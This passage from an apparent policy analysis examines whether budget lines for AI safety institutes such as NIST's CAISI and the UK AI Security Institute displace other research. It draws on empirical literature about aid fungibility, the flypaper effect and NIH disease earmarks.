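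The same extra $1 million may well explain both gaps. NIST may have added money to the centre from elsewhere in its laboratories, or it may count costs, such as a share of administration, that the committees left out. In the first case CAISI grew by 10% with money taken from other laboratory work, while in the second it did not grow. Subtracting the $10 million in one document from the $28.0 million in another gives an increase of $18.0 million for the 2027 request, which is $1.0 million too much.

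Subtracting CAISI from NIST's AI total leaves $45.0 million for the agency's other AI work, using either the committees' figures or NIST's own. This remainder matters for measuring displacement within AI safety because it includes the work that an expanded CAISI could most easily absorb. It also includes research on measurement and standards with little connection to serious harm, so $45.0 million is an upper limit on the safety work outside CAISI that NIST counts as AI.

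None of these figures shows what CAISI spent. Some of a budget line of "up to" $10 million may go unused, and the centre may cost more than its line suggests if it borrows staff from another NIST laboratory. A better measure would combine the centre's obligations, the sums that NIST has legally committed to pay, with the number of staff who moved from other NIST teams.

### The 2027 request

The administration asked Congress to raise CAISI's budget from $11.0 million to $28.0 million in 2027 while cutting the budget of NIST's laboratories by $114.7 million. The table combines Szakal's laboratory totals with the figures for individual fields in the House Science Committee paper. The row just above the total is the total minus the other rows.

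| Laboratory work, $ million | 2026 | 2027 request | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | 11.0 | 28.0 | +17.0 |
| Other AI work | 45.0 | 45.0 | 0 |
| Quantum information science | 90.0 | 62.0 | −28.0 |
| Biotechnology and biomanufacturing | 57.0 | 38.0 | −19.0 |
| All other laboratory work | 640.9 | 556.2 | −84.7 |
| Total | 843.9 | 729.2 | −114.7 |

NIST's other AI work stays at $45.0 million, so CAISI's gain does not come from there, at least on paper. Funding for everything outside AI falls by $131.7 million, or about 17%. Quantum science loses 31% and biotechnology 33%, while the remaining laboratory work loses 13%.

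Quantum science and biotechnology are on a list of areas in which NIST "would plan to protect investments", along with AI, cybersecurity, communications and measurement services. An analyst who relied on the list would have wrongly ruled out cuts to either field. Congress may have set their 2026 budgets higher than the administration wanted, or NIST may mean to protect certain projects within each field rather than the field's whole budget. Either way, identifying which fields lose money requires the budget amounts as well as the list.

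The House Science Committee paper gives CAISI's requested total as $27 million, $1 million less than NIST's slide. The paper appears to leave out $0.947 million in "adjustments" to the 2026 base, which are part of the $17.0 million increase for AI. The other $16.053 million would expand CAISI. Adding only the expansion to $11.0 million gives about $27 million, and adding the full increase gives $28.0 million. Such adjustments usually cover rising costs, such as pay. If these do, the smaller figure is the better measure of new work.

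The expansion also includes work that is not safety work in the sense used here. About $11 million would pay for evaluating the performance and vulnerabilities of American and foreign AI systems, and the threats they pose to national security. The other $5 million would pay for research, for publishing evaluations of frontier models (the most capable systems available), and for promoting frontier AI that "protects free speech and American values". Publishing evaluations can reduce serious harm, but promoting frontier AI is harder to count as safety work. A strict reader might count only the $11 million, though even that covers comparisons of performance with Chinese models. Excluding the other $5 million would lower an estimate of additional safety spending by up to a third, before accounting for any displacement.

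The request would also support 34 new positions for AI work. The $16.053 million comes to about $472,000 per position, so much of it must be for things other than salaries, perhaps computing and contracts. Hiring may still limit how fast CAISI can spend the money. Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, told the House science committee that government struggles to recruit testing experts who could earn more in companies, FedScoop reports. He wants people to come for "tours of duty" and thinks CAISI could use more resources. If the positions stay empty, the other laboratories could lose $17.0 million while AI testing gains much less.

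### The House and Senate bills

The House bill would give NIST $445.8 million more than the administration requested, but none of the difference would reach its laboratories. The bill restores $175.0 million for a programme that advises small manufacturers and adds $274.6 million in local projects. The laboratories would get $725.4 million, $3.8 million less than requested. House Appropriations Committee Democrats put the cut at $119 million ($118.5 million in the table).

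McKenzie reports that the House bill would give NIST around $1 billion, $160 million less than in 2026. This matches Szakal's figures without local projects, which fall from $1,183.9 million to $1,025.2 million. With those projects included, NIST would get $1.3 billion, a cut of $547.3 million. The smaller cut is more useful for judging what happens to NIST's own programmes.

If the House figure for the laboratories became law and CAISI received the $28.0 million in the request, the other laboratories would share $697.4 million, $135.5 million less than in 2026. If CAISI instead stayed at $11.0 million, they would share $714.4 million, a loss of $118.5 million. With the laboratory total fixed, expanding CAISI would therefore cost the other laboratories $17.0 million, and they would lose the remaining $118.5 million whether or not CAISI grew.

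The Senate bill of November 2026 gives NIST $1.1 billion, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, which has no separate figure for the laboratories or CAISI. If the Senate matched the House bill on manufacturing and buildings, the laboratories would get about $800 million with no local projects at NIST, or about $526 million with as much for local projects as in the House bill. The rounded total is therefore almost useless for judging whether CAISI would displace other research, or even whether the laboratories' funding would rise or fall.

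Under the stopgap law, CAISI has no 2027 increase to spend yet, and a late full-year act would make hiring even harder. If Congress approved the full $17.0 million at the end of March 2027, CAISI would have half the fiscal year left to use it. Estimates for 2027 should count only the amount CAISI can commit that year and count money it carries forward as 2028 spending.

### Twenty million and a hundred million

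H.R. 9363 would authorise $20 million a year for CAISI, $8.0 million less than the administration requested for 2027. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the amount "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He withdrew the amendment because he did not think anyone could yet know how much CAISI needed. He expected to have a better idea by the time the bill was ready for a vote by the full House.

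| Figure for CAISI | Origin | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $10 million | Explanatory statement for 2026 | In force |
| $11.0 million | NIST's own figure for 2026 | Base for the 2027 request |
| $20 million a year | H.R. 9363 | Would authorise but not provide money |
| $27 million or $28.0 million | Administration's request for 2027 | Needs an appropriation |
| $100 million a year | Obernolte's amendment to H.R. 9363 | Withdrawn |

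The $100 million offer never reached a vote, so advocates cannot accurately cite it as a sum the committee approved. The figure is still some evidence of what a senior supporter thinks the centre needs, and Zoe Lofgren, the committee's leading Democrat, said she would have supported it.

Obernolte also proposed removing a cap on the number of "critical technical experts" CAISI could hire, but withdrew that amendment too. If the cap became law, it could prevent CAISI from using a larger appropriation to do more testing, because testing depends on scarce specialists. The centre could buy computing or pay contractors instead, but that may produce less per dollar than spending on staff.

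H.R. 9363 could displace safety work without adding any funding. According to the House Science Committee's record of the meeting, the committee adopted an amendment by Representative George Whitesides that tasks CAISI with assessing trends in autonomous AI research and development, in which AI systems do AI research themselves. If the bill became law and CAISI's appropriation stayed the same, this work would take staff time from other evaluations, though it may be more valuable than they are.

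### The British institute

The British government announced £240 million for the AI Security Institute over four years, or £60 million a year. The institute had £66 million in 2025/26. Keeping its budget at that level for the four years would take £264 million, £24 million more than the government announced.

Inflation widens the gap. If prices rose by 2% a year, the institute would need about £277 million over the four years to keep the purchasing power of its 2025/26 budget. The £60 million for the last year would be worth about £55 million in 2025/26 prices, 16% less than that year's budget of £66 million.

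How much the announcement added depends on what ministers would otherwise have done.

| Without the decision, the institute would have received | Four-year total (£ million) | What £240 million adds (£ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because it would have closed | 0 | 240 |
| Half its 2025/26 budget | 132 | 108 |
| The same £66 million a year | 264 | −24 |
| £66 million a year, raised by 2% a year | 277 | −37 |

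An advocate could defend the first row with evidence that ministers were planning to close the institute, or the second with evidence of a proposal to halve it. Without such evidence, the flat baseline is more natural, and it leaves no increase to claim. The size of the announcement is then no evidence of the campaign's effect, though the campaign may have prevented a deeper cut.

The same problem arises with CAISI's third $10 million. It added nothing compared with a flat budget, but if Congress would otherwise have dropped the line, it preserved the whole sum. Multi-year totals make it easier in Britain to mistake steady funding for an increase. Congress funds CAISI one year at a time, so anyone announcing a steady $10 million a year as $40 million would have to count years that Congress has not yet funded.

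The institute's budget line, only about 0.4% of DSIT's research budget over the four years, falls while that budget grows. Three things could each explain these totals. Other research may have displaced £6 million a year of AI safety, the 2025/26 budget may have included one-off costs that the institute no longer has to meet, or DSIT may have expected to add money later.

The institute may still be displacing other research, although the line is falling. If DSIT would otherwise have given the £60 million to universities, they lose that sum every year, even while their total budget rises.

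DSIT could restore a flat budget by adding £24 million over the four years, less than 1% of the £3.1 billion it has yet to divide among programmes. An analyst should add any such top-up to the £240 million before comparing the total with a baseline, and should not count it as a separate gain until the total passes £264 million.

### Why a rising line beside falling ones does not prove displacement

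In the 2027 request, CAISI rises by $17.0 million and NIST's laboratory work outside AI falls by $131.7 million. These figures don't show whether CAISI's increase displaced other laboratory work, because that depends on how much the administration would have cut without it. If the cut would still have been $131.7 million, the increase displaced nothing; if it would have been $114.7 million, the increase displaced $17.0 million.

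Whether the money for a larger CAISI would come from the other laboratories depends on the order in which the White House budget office made its decisions. It might have settled on $729.2 million for the laboratories first and left NIST to fund CAISI from that total, in which case the other laboratories would bear the full cost. Or it might have planned $712.2 million for the laboratories and added $17.0 million because it wanted a larger CAISI, in which case they would bear none of it. The budget office's instructions to NIST before the request became public would help to show which happened, but the administration does not normally publish them.

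Most of the cut probably had other causes. Federal Budget IQ's figures imply that the administration had asked for about $757 million for NIST's research account a year earlier, $100 million less than the account received in 2025. The 2027 figure is only $28 million lower than that request. McKenzie reports that the administration justified the latest cuts as a way to end "wasteful spending" and accused NIST of having a "radical climate agenda". The administration also proposed cutting other agencies by more than the laboratories' 13.6%, including 23% at NASA, 28% at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which runs the weather service, and more than 50% at the National Science Foundation. A $17.0 million increase at NIST cannot explain those reductions, which amount to billions of dollars.

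This evidence is stronger for the laboratory total than for individual programmes. Even if the administration was determined to cut the laboratories by $114.7 million, it might have cut quantum science less had it not wanted to expand CAISI. That trade-off is plausible because quantum science, biotechnology and AI all belong to one new budget programme, whose managers can presumably compare them directly. But the House Science Committee lists the increase and the two cuts separately, without showing that money taken from one field went to another.

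Earlier years weaken the case further, since NIST's laboratories lost funding in 2026 even though CAISI's line was flat. With so few years of data and so many other influences on NIST's budget, even a perfect correlation between the two lines would prove little.

Reclassifying an agency's work can also create a false pattern. The 2027 request replaces the three old categories of NIST's research account with seven new programmes, so a programme that appears to grow may only have taken over another's staff. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists increases, decreases and terminations, and includes a table that converts the old categories into the new ones. An analyst should use that table before comparing programme budgets across the two years.

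Documents that link a particular cost to a particular source of money are better evidence. NIST's 2024 decision to reprogramme laboratory funds for the institute, for example, identifies the account the money came from, though not the projects that lost it. The 2027 request contains another example, unrelated to AI. If Congress ends the federal programme for small manufacturers, the administration wants to use money left over from 2026 to pay for an "orderly shutdown". A similar statement that NIST would pay for CAISI's new staff with money from closing a named quantum project would be much stronger evidence of displacement than any pair of budget lines, although NIST might have closed the project anyway.

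## What happened to earmarked aid, grants and lottery revenue

We can't tell from a few years of NIST budgets what the agency would have spent without CAISI. Foreign aid and grants between governments are easier to study because many recipients get different amounts in different years. Researchers can compare them to estimate how much of its own money a government withdraws when outside money arrives. The estimates range from nothing to more than a dollar for each dollar given. Much of this spread depends on which spending account researchers measured and how long after the money arrived they measured it.

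### Foreign aid by sector

Feyzioglu and colleagues fitted their model of partial offsetting to 128 annual observations from 14 developing countries between 1971 and 1990. They estimated how much a government's spending in a sector, including aid, rose with each extra dollar of cheap loans for that sector, if its spending from other sources stayed the same. A rise of a full dollar would mean a displacement rate of zero.

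In transport and communication, spending rose by 92 cents per dollar, a displacement rate of 0.08. In energy it rose by 36 cents, a rate of 0.64. In agriculture it fell by 5 cents, a rate of 1.05, so governments withdrew slightly more than the lenders provided. These estimates are imprecise. The 95% range for transport runs from about −0.4 to 0.5, so governments may have offset half of the money even there. The range for health, about −1.3 to 4.0, is too wide to show whether the money added to spending or displaced it.

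The article's summary also lists education among the sectors where governments diverted loans, but the basic estimate for education is as imprecise as the one for health. The conclusion about education depends on a second method, which estimates all the sectors together, and on using figures for public investment. When the second method is applied to figures for central government spending, the result for education is also unclear.

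The sample is another weakness. Feyzioglu and colleagues had sector data only for these 14 countries, where a dollar of aid raised total government spending by 95 cents. In a larger group of 38 countries, it raised total spending by only 33 cents, and they conclude that the rest paid for lower taxes. The sector rates therefore come from countries where aid raised total spending unusually strongly. The sector data also covered only loans. If countries that received more loans for energy also received more grants for it, the estimate attributes spending funded by grants to the loans, and the true displacement rate is higher than estimated.

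They suggest two reasons why transport loans stayed in transport. Lenders often required the government to pay a large share of the project's cost, and transport projects are large and indivisible. A government that receives money for a bridge cannot easily build a fifth less of it. Much of an AI institute's work is easier to cut in small amounts, because an agency can run ten fewer model evaluations or move two testers to another team.

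### Health aid and money outside the budget

Lu, Schneider and colleagues (2010) concluded in *Public financing of health in developing countries* that health aid to governments displaced some of what those governments spent on health from domestic sources. Harvard Medical School, which took part in the work, reported this effect for some of the poorest countries. The paper also reported that domestic health spending in low-income countries had doubled over 12 years, reaching $18 billion in 2006. Both findings can be true because a government can offset aid by raising its own spending more slowly than it would have without the aid.

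Later work with the same data, for 1995 to 2006, found that the displacement result depended on a few unusual countries and that the response varied greatly between countries.

*Is Foreign Aid Fungible?* (Van de Sijpe, 2013) raised a more basic objection, about bookkeeping. If a donor hires foreign trainers for a country's hospitals and pays them $10 million directly, the health ministry's budget does not change. A researcher who counts the $10 million as aid but does not find it in the ministry's spending will wrongly conclude that the ministry withdrew $10 million of its own. Without displacement, recorded spending rises by a dollar for each dollar of aid that enters the budget and does not change for aid that stays outside it.

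He tested this on 108 countries from 1990 to 2003. With all aid combined, a dollar of education aid raised recorded education spending by less than a cent, and a dollar of health aid raised health spending by 26 cents. Under the usual interpretation, the displacement rates are about 1 for education and 0.74 for health. He then separated aid to government programmes, which mostly enters the budget, from technical cooperation, such as training and expert advice, which mostly does not. Technical cooperation makes up more than 70% of education aid and about 40% of health aid.

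The displacement nearly disappeared. Programme aid raised recorded spending by $1.21 per dollar in education and 84 cents in health, so the displacement rates were −0.21 and 0.16. Technical cooperation left recorded spending almost unchanged. In education, the estimates for technical cooperation are precise, with a 95% range of about −0.2 to 0.2, but the estimate for programme aid is much less so, with a range of −1.3 to 0.9.

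Most countries received very little programme aid, so a single country can change the estimates a lot. Leaving out Lesotho lowers the effect of education programme aid from $1.21 to $0.82, and leaving out Tonga raises it to $1.51. The result also depends on the comparison used. When Van de Sijpe dropped the most influential countries and compared changes from one year to the next, the programme aid estimates implied displacement rates of 1.34 in education and 1.19 in health. This is a harsh test, because errors in the aid data have a larger effect on yearly changes and push the apparent rate towards one. Still, his evidence that governments do not offset technical cooperation is much stronger than his evidence on money that passes through the budget. Later work with the same proxy found partial offsetting of aid that passes through the budget and no offsetting of other aid.

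A reply, *The fungibility of health aid* (2013), accepts the distinction but calls his conclusions overstated. It argues that the data behind the 2010 study record aid inside the budget well enough, and it adds 23 countries and four more years to them.

Analysts can make the same bookkeeping mistake with an AI institute. If another agency lends CAISI ten engineers and keeps paying them, CAISI does more work while its budget line stays the same. An analyst who counts the engineers as new support but looks for their cost in NIST's spending won't find it there, and will wrongly infer displacement.

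### Why economists expected grants to leak

In the standard theory, a $1 million grant to a town is equivalent to making its residents $1 million richer. The theory predicts that the town will spend as much of the grant on public services as residents would choose to spend from that extra income, and return the rest through tax cuts. Hines and Thaler (1995), in *The Flypaper Effect*, put the predicted increase in spending for most American states at 5 to 10% of the grant, which would be $50,000 to $100,000 for this town.

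Governments actually spent much more of the money. In a review titled *The Flypaper Effect*, Inman (2008) reports that a dollar of grant money typically raised public spending by 30 cents to a dollar, while a dollar of private income raised it by 2 to 5 cents. The economist Arthur Okun named the pattern after flypaper because the money stuck where it hit. These results imply a displacement rate between zero and 0.7 for public spending as a whole. By that measure, a state that receives a dollar for drug treatment and spends it on prisons has a rate of zero, even though treatment has gained nothing.

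### Highway grants and political bargaining

Knight (2000), in *The Flypaper Effect Unstuck*, argued that researchers had misidentified why spending rises with grants. In 1983 Massachusetts planned to replace an elevated road in Boston with a tunnel, a project known as the Big Dig. In 1985 the Speaker of the US House, who represented the state, secured federal money for it. Highway grants to Massachusetts and highway spending there then rose together, with a correlation of 0.94. A researcher would credit the grants with the increase in spending, although the state's wish for the tunnel led to both.

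In Knight's model of bargaining in Congress, this problem is general. The member who writes the bill needs a majority, and the cheapest votes come from the states that most want roads, because they value road money almost as much as cash. Those states get the grants, but they would have spent heavily on roads anyway.

To get around this, Knight used only the part of each state's grants that he could predict from its power in Congress, measured by its seats on the transport committees, the share of its members in the majority party and their years of service. The flypaper effect disappears in the published version, *Endogenous Federal Grants and Crowd-out of State Government Spending* (Knight, 2002). Between 1983 and 1997, each dollar of grants raised highway spending by 12 cents, a displacement rate of 0.88.

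That figure has a standard error of 0.42, so its 95% range runs from about 0.1 to 1.7, which is consistent with complete displacement but also with a rate of one half. It was still influential. *The Road of Federal Infrastructure Spending Passes Through the States* (Leduc and Wilson, 2022) cites the Congressional Budget Office's higher estimates of crowding out as an example of its influence.

Leduc and Wilson reproduced the result and then changed its ingredients one after another.

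| Estimate for state highway grants | Extra highway spending per grant dollar | Displacement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Knight's original | $0.12 | 0.88 |
| Same years and method, allowing for national changes from year to year | $0.53 | 0.47 |
| The same, with data to 2018 | $1.56 | −0.56 |
| Data to 2018, grants predicted from the federal formulas | $1.17 | −0.17 |
| The same source of variation, added up over six years | about $1.30 | about −0.30 |

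The second row controls for events that affected all states in the same year, such as a recession or a change in federal policy. The fourth row replaces political power, which predicted grants poorly, with the formulas Congress uses to divide most highway money. These formulas depend on quantities such as a state's share of interstate lanes, measured three years earlier, and predict grants very well.

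The result for 1983 to 2018 is the better guide to highway grants, but it has weaknesses too. A state that builds more roads can eventually earn more formula money, and the three-year lag reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. A rate below zero is also surprising unless the grants lead states to spend more of their own money, as a matching rule would. Few agencies have to match the money in a budget line like CAISI's.

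In 2017, Leduc and Wilson studied the highway grants in the 2009 stimulus act, again using variation in grants created by the formulas. States spent close to the full grant on highways in the first year and roughly two dollars per grant dollar by 2011. Leduc and Wilson warn that this result may not hold in normal years because the recession and the stimulus were so unusual.

In their long-run results, states with large savings passed more of the grant through to highways, possibly because they had less need to divert it. The laboratories around CAISI are in the opposite position, since their budget shrank in 2026 and a much smaller one is proposed for 2027. On this evidence, offsetting is more likely at NIST now than it would be if its budget were growing.

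### School grants and the passage of time

Nora Gordon's 2004 study of the Title I school grants provides the clearest example of an offset that grows over time. She used jumps in the grant when new census counts entered the formula, because districts could not influence these jumps through their own budgets. Inman reports that each extra dollar raised school spending by a full dollar in the first year. Within three years the effect had disappeared, and districts had used most of the money to lower local taxes.

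The displacement rate rose from zero to near one even though the grant didn't change. An evaluator who looked after twelve months would have concluded that the whole grant added to spending. The likely reason for the rise is that districts had already set their taxes when the money came and needed a few budget rounds to adjust.

Offsets do not always grow, and Inman describes three studies in which the spending lasted. Helen Ladd found that states spent 40 cents of each dollar of the extra tax revenue they received by accident after the federal tax reform of 1986. Dahlberg and colleagues studied Swedish municipalities that qualified for extra aid by losing more than 2% of their residents to other places over ten years. Compared with municipalities just short of the threshold, those just past it spent all of the extra aid and cut no taxes. Monica Singhal studied the money that American states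 received from a legal settlement with the tobacco industry.

Highway spending moved the other way, with grants adding more over six years than in the first year. Part of the reason is that one grant tends to be followed by others. Leduc and Wilson find that an extra dollar of highway grants this year leads to a total of slightly more than two dollars in grants over about five years. An analyst therefore has to compare later spending with later grants too, because what looks like a delayed response to the first grant may be a response to a later one.

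A Mercatus Center commentary on federal grants puts the later rise in state and local taxes at about 40 cents per grant dollar, because states are reluctant to close programmes they built with federal money when the grants end. If that happens with AI testing, an earmark may add to spending after it has expired. For health aid, Dieleman and Hanlon (2013), in *Measuring the displacement and replacement of government health expenditure*, treat the effect of a fall in aid as an open question and test rises and falls separately. A government that closed its own clinics when aid arrived may not reopen them when aid ends, in which case the earmark has done lasting harm to the services it was meant to support.

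### Lottery money and other reserved revenue

Many American states promise their lottery profits to schools. Under the model of binding earmarks, such promises are weak because states would spend far more than those profits on schools anyway. Suppose a state spends $5 billion a year on schools and its lottery earns $200 million. The state can add the lottery money to the schools budget, take out $200 million of ordinary revenue, and still keep its promise. If it treats the lottery money as general income and schools get 30 cents of each extra dollar of income, schools gain $60 million and the displacement rate is 0.7.

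Voters may accept a tax or a lottery because its revenue is earmarked for a particular purpose, and the state can then spend the money more widely. This is consistent with Crowley and Hoffer's finding that earmarked tax revenue mainly raised spending outside the named category.

The tobacco settlement is a closer parallel to AI safety because the programmes were small. The settlement money was only loosely associated with tobacco control, and according to Inman, Singhal found that states spent 20 cents of each dollar on it. That is a displacement rate of 0.8 if the whole dollar was expected to go to tobacco control. But an extra dollar of residents' ordinary income raised tobacco control spending by approximately nothing, so the source of the money did affect how states spent it.

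### Rival explanations and a small new programme

Whether these results carry over to a research agency depends on why money sticks, and economists still disagree about that.

Some of the measured flypaper effect may come from misclassified grants. If a grant requires a match, each dollar a government spends on the purpose costs it less than a dollar, so it spends more. A researcher who treats such a grant as a fixed sum will overestimate the flypaper effect. Project grants can contain a hidden match, because the agency awarding them may prefer towns that offer more of their own money. Inman accepts that these errors occur but thinks they don't fully explain the effect, since studies that classify grants correctly still find it. He also rejects the idea that researchers have merely underestimated how much private income raises government spending. State and local spending was at most 15%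 of income in the period studied, so an extra dollar of income should raise it by no more than about 15 cents, well below most estimates for grants.

If misread data explains the flypaper effect, a small budget line with no matching requirement will add less to spending than the literature suggests. Knight's bargaining problem is another reason to expect a smaller effect. Agencies that receive a safety line tend to be those whose leaders wanted to work on safety, so some of the growth in spending that follows would have happened without it.

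Hines and Thaler favour the psychological explanation that people keep separate mental accounts for public and private money and do not move sums between them even when they could. By this reasoning, an agency would keep spending a separately named budget line on its purpose for years, because officials would think of it as the institute's money. A line within a general laboratory account would not have this protection. But some governments do move the money. The districts Gordon studied did so within three years, and small school districts in New York treated state aid much like residents' own income from the start.

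Large districts in New York, with more than 20,000 pupils, spent all their aid. Inman takes this contrast as a sign that politics best explains the effect. In this account, voters cannot specify in advance everything elected officials must do, and they have less control over officials in large governments than in small ones, so officials who want bigger budgets keep the money. For an AI safety budget line, this explanation predicts that little money returns to taxpayers, but not where the money goes within the agency. A director who wants a larger agency will accept $10 million for AI testing but may still prefer to spend it on quantum research.

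How much of the money reaches its intended use then depends on who monitors it. In Uganda, only 15 cents of each dollar of central school aid originally reached the schools, and district officials captured the rest. After reforms that published the amounts and gave village councils power to monitor them, 85 cents arrived. Inman cites the case as a lesson in designing grants, and it suggests that publishing what CAISI actually spends would lower the displacement rate.

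Vegh and Vuletin, in *Unsticking the Flypaper Effect Using Distortionary Taxation*, offer an explanation of the effect that doesn't assume anyone is making a mistake. Taxes damage the economy as well as taking money, so a grant dollar is worth more to a government than a dollar it has to raise in taxes. Their model predicts that more of a grant stays in public spending where tax rates are higher and where private spending is a poor substitute for public services, and they find both patterns in Argentine provinces and Brazilian states. The theory applies to governments that levy taxes, so it may describe Congress, but it doesn't explain how NIST divides a fixed laboratory budget.

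### Which settings resemble a line in a research agency

The ranges in the table follow from the published standard errors or test statistics. The rate for aid covers spending within the named sector, while the rates for the state windfall and the Swedish aid cover all of the recipient's spending.

| Money | Estimate from | Displacement rate | 95% range, or change over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport loans, 14 countries | Feyzioglu and colleagues | 0.08 | −0.4 to 0.5 |
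| Energy loans, 14 countries | Feyzioglu and colleagues | 0.64 | 0.5 to 0.8 |
| Agriculture loans, 14 countries | Feyzioglu and colleagues | 1.05 | 0.7 to 1.4 |
| Education aid inside the budget | Van de Sijpe | −0.21 | −1.3 to 0.9 |
| Health aid inside the budget | Van de Sijpe | 0.16 | −0.4 to 0.8 |
| Education aid outside the budget | Van de Sijpe | 0.01 | −0.2 to 0.2 |
| Health aid outside the budget | Van de Sijpe | −0.01 | −0.6 to 0.6 |
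| State highway grants, 1983–97 | Knight | 0.88 | 0.1 to 1.7 |
| State highway grants, 1983–2018 | Leduc and Wilson | −0.17 | About −0.3 over six years |
| School grants (Title I) | Gordon, as reported by Inman | 0 | Most of the grant within three years |
| State windfall after the 1986 tax reform | Ladd, as reported by Inman | 0.60 | Lasting |
| Aid to shrinking Swedish municipalities | Dahlberg and colleagues, as reported by Inman | 0 | Lasting |
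| Tobacco settlement, share not spent on tobacco control | Singhal, as reported by Inman | 0.80 | Lasting |

The grant studies are of limited use here because an agency cannot cut taxes. When a school district offsets a grant, the money goes back to households, whereas money that NIST offsets from a safety line moves to another laboratory and remains public research. The Swedish rate of zero therefore does not show that a safety line adds to safety spending. The aid studies by sector are closer to the NIST case because they track a government that moves money among its own purposes.

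Among the aid results, loans for energy and agriculture resemble a budget line for work that an agency already does and can easily shrink, while transport loans resemble a new facility that the agency would not have built and cannot build in part. CAISI resembles both. The institute was new in 2024, but NIST already tested AI systems, and in 2026 it still had $45 million of other AI work it could take money from. For a budget line that expanded this older work, a rate closer to the one for energy would be more appropriate.

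Tobacco control deserves attention even though it has only one estimate, because it involved small programmes inside large governments with many other uses for the money. The tobacco estimate of 0.8 is probably too high for CAISI, whose budget line ties the money to its recipient more firmly than a legal settlement does. Lottery money for schools is the poorest match, because a lottery supplies a small part of a very large budget, while a safety earmark may exceed everything the agency would otherwise have spent on the purpose. Highway grants also fit badly, since Congress divides them by formula among fifty state governments that would all have built roads anyway.

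Displacement can grow over time at an agency, as it can in a school district. NIST has no tax rate to lower, but it can save money gradually by leaving posts empty in an older AI team as people retire. CAISI's budget line reached its third year in 2026, and Gordon's districts had offset most of their grants by the third year. A displacement rate near zero is reasonable for the first year of a line that pays for work the agency did not do before. For established work several years on, the aid and school results make 0.6 or more a better starting point. An average of the whole table would suit neither case.

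## Whether one research programme's gain is another's loss

Most estimates of displacement come from governments that moved money among roads, schools and clinics. Research budgets are a closer match for an AI safety earmark, but the evidence on them is limited to correlations and a few budget histories. Nobody seems to have measured how much each dollar for one research topic reduces funding for others. In *Taking Stock*, Sampat reviewed economic research on the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of research. Economists have studied its peer review and the patents that build on its grants, but have "generally ignored" its division into institutes and done little work on its large targeted programmes. Sampat suggests studying the institutes that Congress created over the objections of NIH's leaders, because the timing of their creation probably had little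 to do with scientific promise.

### Lobbying for rare diseases

Hegde and Sampat's *Can Private Money Buy Public Science?* (2015) followed 955 rare diseases from 1998 to 2008. Patient groups lobbied Congress, and the appropriations committees responded with "soft earmarks", passages in their reports that urge, but do not require, NIH to support research on a disease.

Hegde and Sampat compared each disease with itself over time, after removing changes that affected all diseases in the same year. One more soft earmark was associated with about 18% more money the next year (95% range 5% to 33%) from grants for which NIH had invited proposals on a chosen subject. (Their appendix is unclear on whether they measured earmarks in logarithms. If they did, a first earmark was associated with about 12% more.) Money from grants for projects that scientists had proposed on their own initiative rose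 by about 5%, but that estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. NYU Stern's *New Research Finds that Special Interest Lobbying Does Influence NIH Research Funding* puts the overall effect of lobbying and earmarks at 3 to 15% of NIH's new spending on rare diseases.

These are correlations. A promising discovery could prompt both the earmark and the grants, and the controls for deaths and publications only partly account for this.

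The 5% figure still helps show whether NIH offset an earmark within the same disease. If NIH had paid for the invited projects by turning down other proposals on that disease, the figure should be negative. The bottom of its 95% range is about −4%. For a disease that gets two thirds of its money from unsolicited grants, that would mean losing about 40 cents for each extra dollar of invited research. A complete offset within the disease therefore looks unlikely, which is mildly encouraging for an AI safety earmark at an agency that already does some safety work.

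The study does not test for losses in funding for other diseases, and its design would hide them. If NIH gave one disease an extra $9.54 million by taking $10,000 from each of the other 954, the comparison would show a gain of $9.55 million, although total spending had not changed. If Congress supplied that $9.54 million as new money, the comparison would show a gain of $9.54 million. The two results are almost the same, but the displacement rate for medical research is one in the first case and zero in the second.

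### Smaller shares of a larger budget

A 2012 study by the sociologist Rachel Kahn Best, covering 53 diseases from 1989 to 2007, looked more directly at who lost. Diseases with strong advocacy organisations received millions of dollars more than the rest, according to the University of Michigan's *Disease advocacy has changed how medical research is funded*. The Los Angeles Times' *Medical research funding tied to advocacy, study finds* (2012) described the result as close to a zero-sum game, with cervical cancer and sickle cell anaemia among the biggest losers.

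Yet *Illnesses as Interests*, Best's dissertation on 53 diseases over most of the same years, found that diseases with organised advocates did not take money from those whose advocates were less organised. Gains for one disease spilled over to others.

Both findings can be true if the first is about shares and the second about dollars. If a disease's funding rises from $10 million to $15 million while the total budget doubles from $100 million to $200 million, its share falls from 10% to 7.5%, but its researchers have 50% more to spend. Similarly, the share of NIH's budget for research not aimed at any disease fell slightly, while the amount spent on it grew a lot.

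It is harder to tell whether the campaigns caused the growth. Congress doubled NIH's budget between 1998 and 2003, in the middle of the period that Best's study and Hegde and Sampat's both cover. *Budget Battles* (Best 2019) found that disease campaigns succeeded most when the budget was growing. The campaigns may have persuaded Congress to spend more, or Congress may have agreed to their requests more readily because it already wanted to spend more. Best's reading of congressional debates supports the first explanation, since the campaigns brought in new groups to argue for medical research, but the debates cannot show how much money those groups added.

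### Alzheimer's research and the rest of its institute

Alzheimer's research has received far more dedicated money than any AI safety programme. Funding for Alzheimer's and related dementias rose from about $630 million in 2015 to about $3.8 billion in 2023 (NIH, 2024). The Alzheimer's Impact Movement, an advocacy group, puts the annual sum at more than $3.9 billion after Congress added $100 million for 2026.

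Much of this money goes through the National Institute on Aging, whose total budget grew from about $1.2 billion in 2015 to about $4.4 billion in 2023. That $3.2 billion gain is almost the same as the gain for Alzheimer's research. If the institute had received every extra Alzheimer's dollar, funding for its other work would have stayed roughly level in cash and lost perhaps a fifth of its purchasing power. Other parts of NIH received some of the money, so funding for the institute's other work probably did better than that.

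Researchers who study ageing itself are unhappy with their share. In *Realigning for Impact* (2026), the Alliance for Longevity Initiatives complains that the institute's Division of Aging Biology receives only $346 million, less than a tenth of the Alzheimer's total. The division is small, but the comparison doesn't show that Alzheimer's research is the reason.

Some of the Alzheimer's money also reached scientists in other fields. In 2023 NIH added 203 Alzheimer's supplements, worth $70.5 million, to grants on other subjects. At about $347,000 each on average, these could pay for extra staff in laboratories that mainly work on something else. A narrow earmark can therefore harm other fields less than it appears to from the budget, though the named topic also gains a little less.

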